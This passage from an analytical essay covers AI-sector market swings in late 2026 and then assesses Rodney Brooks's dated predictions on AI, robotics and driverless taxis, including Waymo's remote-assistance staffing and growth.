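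But Huang was away for only 11 days. Nvidia's board brought him back on 23 November after President Trump urged it to, as Peck (2026) reported in *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*. The shares jumped by more than 30 percent in early trading, according to Global Times' *Nvidia reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO with immediate effect* (2026), so investors had evidently been worried about losing Huang as well as about the economics of AI. His absence can't account for the whole fall, though, because the shares were still about 34 percent below their October record on 1 December, as the Associated Press reported in *Nvidia, other AI stocks rise and help Wall Street recover* (2026).

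Nvidia's sales, meanwhile, kept growing. *Nvidia's First Report Without Jensen Huang* (Phillips, 2026) gives revenue of $115.8 billion for the company's latest quarter and a forecast of $130 billion for the next. This is strong evidence that companies hadn't stopped buying chips, but it doesn't show whether they will earn enough from them. If Nvidia helps finance its customers, its revenue also overstates demand.

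Anthropic's share listing on 19 November directly tested Marcus's pessimism and showed that investors hadn't abandoned AI. He had written that the company had hoped for a valuation of $2 trillion and would now be lucky to get $1.5 trillion. It raised $81.3 billion at $83 a share, the most ever raised in a listing, as CBS News reported in *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The shares briefly reached $114.99, which valued the company at more than $2 trillion. They closed at just over $97, on a day when American share indexes hit seven-month lows, according to Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*. With the same number of shares, the offer price valued Anthropic at about $1.45 trillion, close to Marcus's figure, and the closing price at about $1.7 trillion.

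OpenAI had a harder time. After postponing its own listing, it sought at least $30 billion in September at a valuation of around $1.4 trillion. By early November it had reportedly raised $11 billion at $1.25 trillion, as Deutscher (2026) wrote in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*. A few days later, *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) cited a CNBC report that put the total at $15 billion. That was half the minimum OpenAI had sought, and the valuation was lower than it had wanted, though still well above February's.

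The recovery in share prices didn't last. On 4 December Nvidia fell 8.1 percent and CoreWeave 12 percent during trading, according to the Associated Press article *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026). The Wall Street Journal had reported that OpenAI was behind its internal revenue targets for the quarter, which added to doubts about whether AI would earn enough to justify the spending on chips and data centers. Such doubts about revenue are much closer to the trouble Marcus predicted than a dispute over Nvidia's leadership.

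AI shares have fallen steeply so far, but funding has not collapsed. In his posts, Marcus forecasts a financial crash but not the AI winter that Rodney Brooks warned of in 2024. Two months of falling share prices can't show that a winter has begun.

Past busts within AI mostly moved money from one area of AI to another. *我们研究了914家AI公司，重新理解了泡沫* ("We studied 914 AI companies and came to understand bubbles anew"), published by the Chinese business site Huxiu in 2026, reports that funding for office-automation software once fell 86 percent in two years, and that funding for computer vision fell 67 percent. But total private investment in AI never stayed at half its former level for long, because investors moved on to the next idea.

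That may be harder this time. The study found that AI now takes 82.7 percent of American venture capital, and that much of the money for the boom comes from large companies' own funds and from debt. Capital spending by four technology giants has risen to 2.44 percent of American GDP, and the study estimates that companies have issued more than $680 billion of AI-related bonds. Lenders were already growing wary in mid-November, when Marcus shared a Bloomberg report that banks were dumping AI loans and some buyers of technology bonds were refusing to buy more.

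## Rodney Brooks's dated predictions and annual scorecards

Rodney Brooks put a year on nearly every forecast he made, whereas Piekniewski never gave a date for the AI winter he predicted and Marcus allowed for valuations to rise before they fell. Brooks is a former director of MIT's AI laboratory and a co-founder of iRobot, which developed the Roomba vacuum cleaner. His list, *My Dated Predictions* (Brooks, 2018), appeared on 1 January 2018 and covers self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight. Brooks (2021) recalled in *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01* that he wrote the list because he saw immense hype about all three and because people were expecting truck drivers' jobs to vanish at any moment.

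Brooks dates his predictions with three labels. NET 2025 means no earlier than 2025, BY 2025 means by that year, and NIML, "not in my lifetime", means not before 2050, just after his 95th birthday. Every January he marks the predictions that have come due as accurate, too pessimistic or too optimistic, without changing their wording. In his January 2025 scorecard, Brooks (2025) added a category called "hemming and hawing", for achievements that look like something he had expected much later but differ from what companies had promised.

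Brooks expects delays because people tend to underestimate how long a technology takes to spread after its first demonstration. He developed this idea in an August 2026 essay, *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (Brooks, 2026). A research idea takes ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, and sometimes much longer. Deployment at scale takes another 20 years or more for software, and longer still for hardware. Reshaping the economy takes over 50 years of deployment. Hype moves far faster than any of these. Brooks saw no advertisements for AI agents on San Francisco's buses in mid-2025, but a year later they were on almost every bus that advertised AI. He thinks forecasters go wrong when they see one of these processes moving quickly and assume the others will keep up.

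Brooks's evidence consists of examples he chose himself, such as Linux, which dates from 1991 but which Microsoft adopted only in 2012. ChatGPT spread much faster than he allows, although trying a chatbot is far easier than rebuilding a business around one. When a reader asked whether the cycles were getting shorter, Brooks replied that this was the "this time is different" mistake. Past cases show that people often make that mistake, but they can't rule out that the pace has changed.

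### The AI entries

Some of Brooks's AI predictions were about what people would say. He expected academics to complain about the limits of deep learning by 2017, which he noted they were already doing, and the popular press to run stories by 2020 saying that its era was over. Journalists can write such stories whether or not they are true, and GPT-3 came out in 2020. Brooks also predicted that investors would realize, no earlier than 2021, that they needed more than deep learning. He admitted that nobody could tell exactly when that happened.

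In the entry most relevant to an AI winter, Brooks predicted that a generally agreed "next big thing" beyond deep learning would emerge no earlier than 2023 and no later than 2027. He added that someone was already working on it and had published papers. In his January 2024 scorecard, Brooks (2024) counted the prediction as correct because LLMs had become the big thing in 2023 and the paper that introduced the Transformer dated from 2017. He said he had been lucky on both counts. A year earlier, he had guessed that the next big thing might be neurosymbolic AI.

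However, LLMs are a form of deep learning. Brooks described them in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) as built on the same sort of networks, with many more layers. He deserves credit for expecting a big change in AI at about the right time, but read literally, the entry hasn't come true. The neighboring entries suggest that he expected progress from deep learning to run out, whereas the next big thing was deep learning on a much larger scale.

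He graded his forecast about conversational agents more strictly. He had predicted an agent that keeps long-term context and doesn't easily fall into repeated patterns, with a laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2023 and deployment in 2025. In January 2024 he gave ChatGPT half the credit, because its replies were varied enough but it couldn't remember anything beyond the current conversation. Two years later he marked the forecast too optimistic and said that LLMs still needed some form of lasting memory. By then he also wanted the agent to talk as if it understood human emotions and expectations, which the 2018 entry doesn't mention.

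Brooks's predictions about robots have held up better. He expected that before 2026 no lab would demonstrate a robot that could get around almost any American home, with its steps and clutter. He expected an expensive product no earlier than 2030 and an affordable one no earlier than 2035. By mid-2026 he still knew of no such demonstration. Amazon's Astro and Matic's vacuum robot navigate houses well but can't handle a step. He also predicted that dexterous robot hands would arrive between 2030 and 2040. Progress on them has been very slow, although suction grippers have become much better at picking things out of jumbled piles.

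Brooks thinks developers are training robots as if they were characters in a video game. A real robot has to control forces and inertia, as a four-year-old does when she opens an unfamiliar door and closes it safely. A humanoid that dances on stage, by contrast, has practiced its routine for that particular floor. Brooks isn't a neutral judge, since he co-founded Robust.AI, which makes a different kind of robot for warehouses. But he could also quote executives at humanoid companies who told the Wall Street Journal in December 2025 that their products weren't ready. AI's progress in language and mathematics hasn't given robots comparable skill with their hands.

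### The weakness of "no earlier than"

In January 2026 Brooks judged that his predictions had held up pretty well, though he had been a little too optimistic. But a NET ("no earlier than") forecast is wrong only if the event happens before the given date, so it is correct even if the event never happens. Only six of his 32 entries on cars and AI have a BY date, a deadline for the event, and three of those are about what academics or journalists would say.

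A NET forecast is still informative if other people expect the event soon. Suppose that in 2018 an optimist gave driverless taxis an 80 percent chance of arriving before 2021, and Brooks gave them 5 percent. If they don't arrive by then, the evidence favors Brooks by nearly five to one, because he gave that outcome a 95 percent chance and the optimist gave it 20 percent. If the optimist gives an event a 3 percent chance and Brooks gives it 1 percent, the ratio when it doesn't happen is 99 to 97, which is almost no evidence.

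Brooks's early predictions about cars were informative because executives had promised the opposite. He had collected 20 of their forecasts from 2017. By January 2026, 18 had come due and, by his reckoning, none had come true. But his predictions aren't independent. If driverless taxis don't work in one city, they won't work in ten or fifty, so a single failure makes several of his predictions correct.

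A "no earlier than" (NET) forecast can be correct and still be a poor estimate. Brooks predicted that electric cars would make up 30 percent of American car sales NET 2027. Their share in 2025 was under 8.5 percent, so he was right, but he now calls the date wildly optimistic. He often treats NET dates as best guesses. In a mid-2026 post, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026), he described his 2030 and 2035 dates for home robots as in "real danger" because nobody had shown a demonstration. Under his own definition, those forecasts would be correct even if the robots never arrived.

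### Driverless taxis

Driverless taxis are a better test because they did arrive. Piekniewski had used the failures of self-driving cars as evidence against deep learning in general, but Brooks made separate forecasts about the cars. He predicted a driverless taxi service in ten major American cities no earlier than 2025 and in 50 of the 100 biggest no earlier than 2028. He expected a service with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points, even in a limited part of one city, no earlier than 2032.

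In 2023 Alphabet's Waymo and General Motors' Cruise were both selling rides in San Francisco in cars with nobody at the wheel. Brooks took almost 40 Cruise rides and believed the cars were driving themselves. Then the New York Times reported that Cruise had 1.5 operations workers per vehicle, who intervened every 2.5 to five miles. Cruise's chief executive replied that remote staff helped 2 to 4 percent of the time, and that he believed the staffing figure included people who cleaned and charged the cars. Brooks concluded that the service wasn't driverless and assumed the same of Waymo. California had already suspended Cruise after one of its cars dragged an injured pedestrian, and General Motors shut Cruise down in December 2024.

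In January 2025 Brooks acknowledged that Waymo's service in San Francisco looked and felt like what he had predicted for no earlier than 2032, eight years early. But he classed it as "hemming and hawing" because people still helped the cars remotely and the cars were less flexible than human drivers about where they stopped. The remote help matters to him mainly because of its cost, since companies wanted driverless taxis to avoid paying drivers.

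Waymo's published figures allow a rough check of that cost. Waymo's *Advice, Not Control* (2026) reports about 70 remote agents on duty at any time in February 2026, or one for every 43 of its 3,000 vehicles, which give over 400,000 rides a week. Seventy agents around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, or less than two minutes per ride, including time spent waiting for requests. About half of them are in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026), and they advise the cars rather than steer them. Waymo also needs other workers, including gig workers paid around $20 for jobs such as shutting a door that a passenger left open. Even so, remote advice takes far less labor than driving.

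The average doesn't show, though, that many cars may need help at once. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars got through more than 7,000 dark traffic signals but kept sending requests for staff to confirm that it was safe to go. The requests piled up, and stationary cars blocked intersections. Waymo paused the service and said it would change the software so that the cars could act more decisively.

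Brooks also complains that companies don't advertise how often their cars request remote help, which he believes is every few miles. All seven companies that Senator Ed Markey questioned said their cars would ignore dangerous advice from remote staff, but Markey's office (2026) reported that a federal investigation of an incident involving a Waymo car cast doubt on this.

Critics say Brooks changes his standard for judging his predictions. In calvinfo's *2026 Predictions Scorecard*, a discussion thread on the programmers' forum Hacker News, one commenter accused him of "heavy handed rules lawyering" and pointed out that Waymo had driven about 10,000 miles per "disengagement" in California in 2024. That figure doesn't address Brooks's point, because disengagements include returns to manual control but not remote advice. In an earlier thread, *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* (2025),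 a commenter said his standard was so ambiguous that probably nothing Waymo did would meet it. Another suggested posting such forecasts on a third-party site like Metaculus.

The complaint is largely fair. Brooks is right that companies had promised cars that needed no human help, but in his 2018 entry he wrote only "driverless" and didn't mention remote staff. In mid-2026 he relaxed the rule for his 50-city forecast and let services like Waymo's count, because he was sure they would fall short anyway. He didn't relax it for the NET 2032 entry, where his only remaining defense would have been Waymo's awkward drop-offs. Under the relaxed rule, he would probably be right about the 50 cities and roughly eight years too pessimistic about the first general service.

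Waymo has also grown faster than Brooks expected. It served five cities at the end of 2025, and he thought it had a good chance of reaching ten in 2026. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) counts 14 after Denver, San Diego and Tampa opened in September. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) counts 13 metropolitan areas at the same point. In late October, Waymo announced nearly 250 square miles of extra coverage across five areas it already served, according to *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026).

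Reaching 50 cities before 2028 would require more than tripling the count in 2027, so that forecast will probably stand. Brooks's date for ten cities was also good, since Waymo passed that number a year after the earliest date he gave. However, the entry also required the cars to have human drivers at other times. Brooks based this condition on Tesla-style private cars, and Waymo's service doesn't meet it. Waymo's growth hasn't been smooth, either. It stopped driving on freeways in May 2026 after several safety incidents, and The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes its cars repeatedly meeting situations they can't handle.

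### The winter warning and the forecasts to 2036

Brooks ended his January 2024 scorecard by telling readers to get their thick coats, because another AI winter might be "just around the corner". He gave the warning no date or label. Michael Hiltzik quoted it in his Los Angeles Times column *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024), which said Brooks's predictions had held up very well. IFLScience's headline, *The AI Winter Is Coming In 2024, A Top Scientist Predicts* (2024), presented this possibility as a definite forecast for that year, which Brooks hadn't made.

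No winter came in 2024 or 2025, and investment in AI grew enormously. In the same scorecard, Brooks had noticed initial signs that LLMs were perhaps past peak hype. Two years later he wrote that hype about AI and robotics was at its peak, and crazier than in any cycle he had seen in 50 years. Like Marcus with "peak bubble", he recognized the hype but misjudged how long it could last. He couldn't have used his theory to estimate this, because hype is the only one of its four time scales to which he gives no length.

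Brooks did change his mind about coding assistants. When he first used ChatGPT for programming, it recommended functions in Apple's software that didn't exist. By January 2026 he thought coding assistants had made "real progress", though in a narrow field. He credited the restrictions that developers build around LLMs, and doubted that more training necessarily made the models better. But he offers no comparison that separates the effect of the restrictions from the effect of better models. Mathematical results from later in 2026 also make it hard to argue that LLMs' progress is narrow.

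Brooks had by then made five forecasts for the decade to 2036, first collected in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade* (Brooks, 2025):

- Successful quantum computers will simulate physical systems rather than do general computation.
- Waymo and Amazon's Zoox will determine whether self-driving cars succeed in the United States, and no other company will matter.
- Robot hands in actual use will remain "pathetic" compared with human ones, and walking humanoids will be unsafe near people unless someone invents new types of mechanical systems.
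- Researchers will try artificial neurons far richer than today's, but no clear winner will emerge.
- LLMs will need to explain which data led to their outputs, and developers will compete over ways to keep them boxed in.

Some of these predictions are easy to score. For example, a large, successful Tesla taxi service would refute the one about cars. The one about LLMs is harder to score because people can disagree about which explanations or restrictions were essential.

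In his mid-2026 post, Brooks dropped the long tables and scored seven predictions early, leaving 19 open. Six of the seven were NET forecasts, including the ones about 50 cities and about robots that physically help elderly people. He counted these as correct because he was sure the events could no longer happen before the dates he had given. The seventh predicted tourist flights to the edge of space more than once a week BY 2026. Blue Origin had paused its flights in January, and Brooks marked himself too optimistic.
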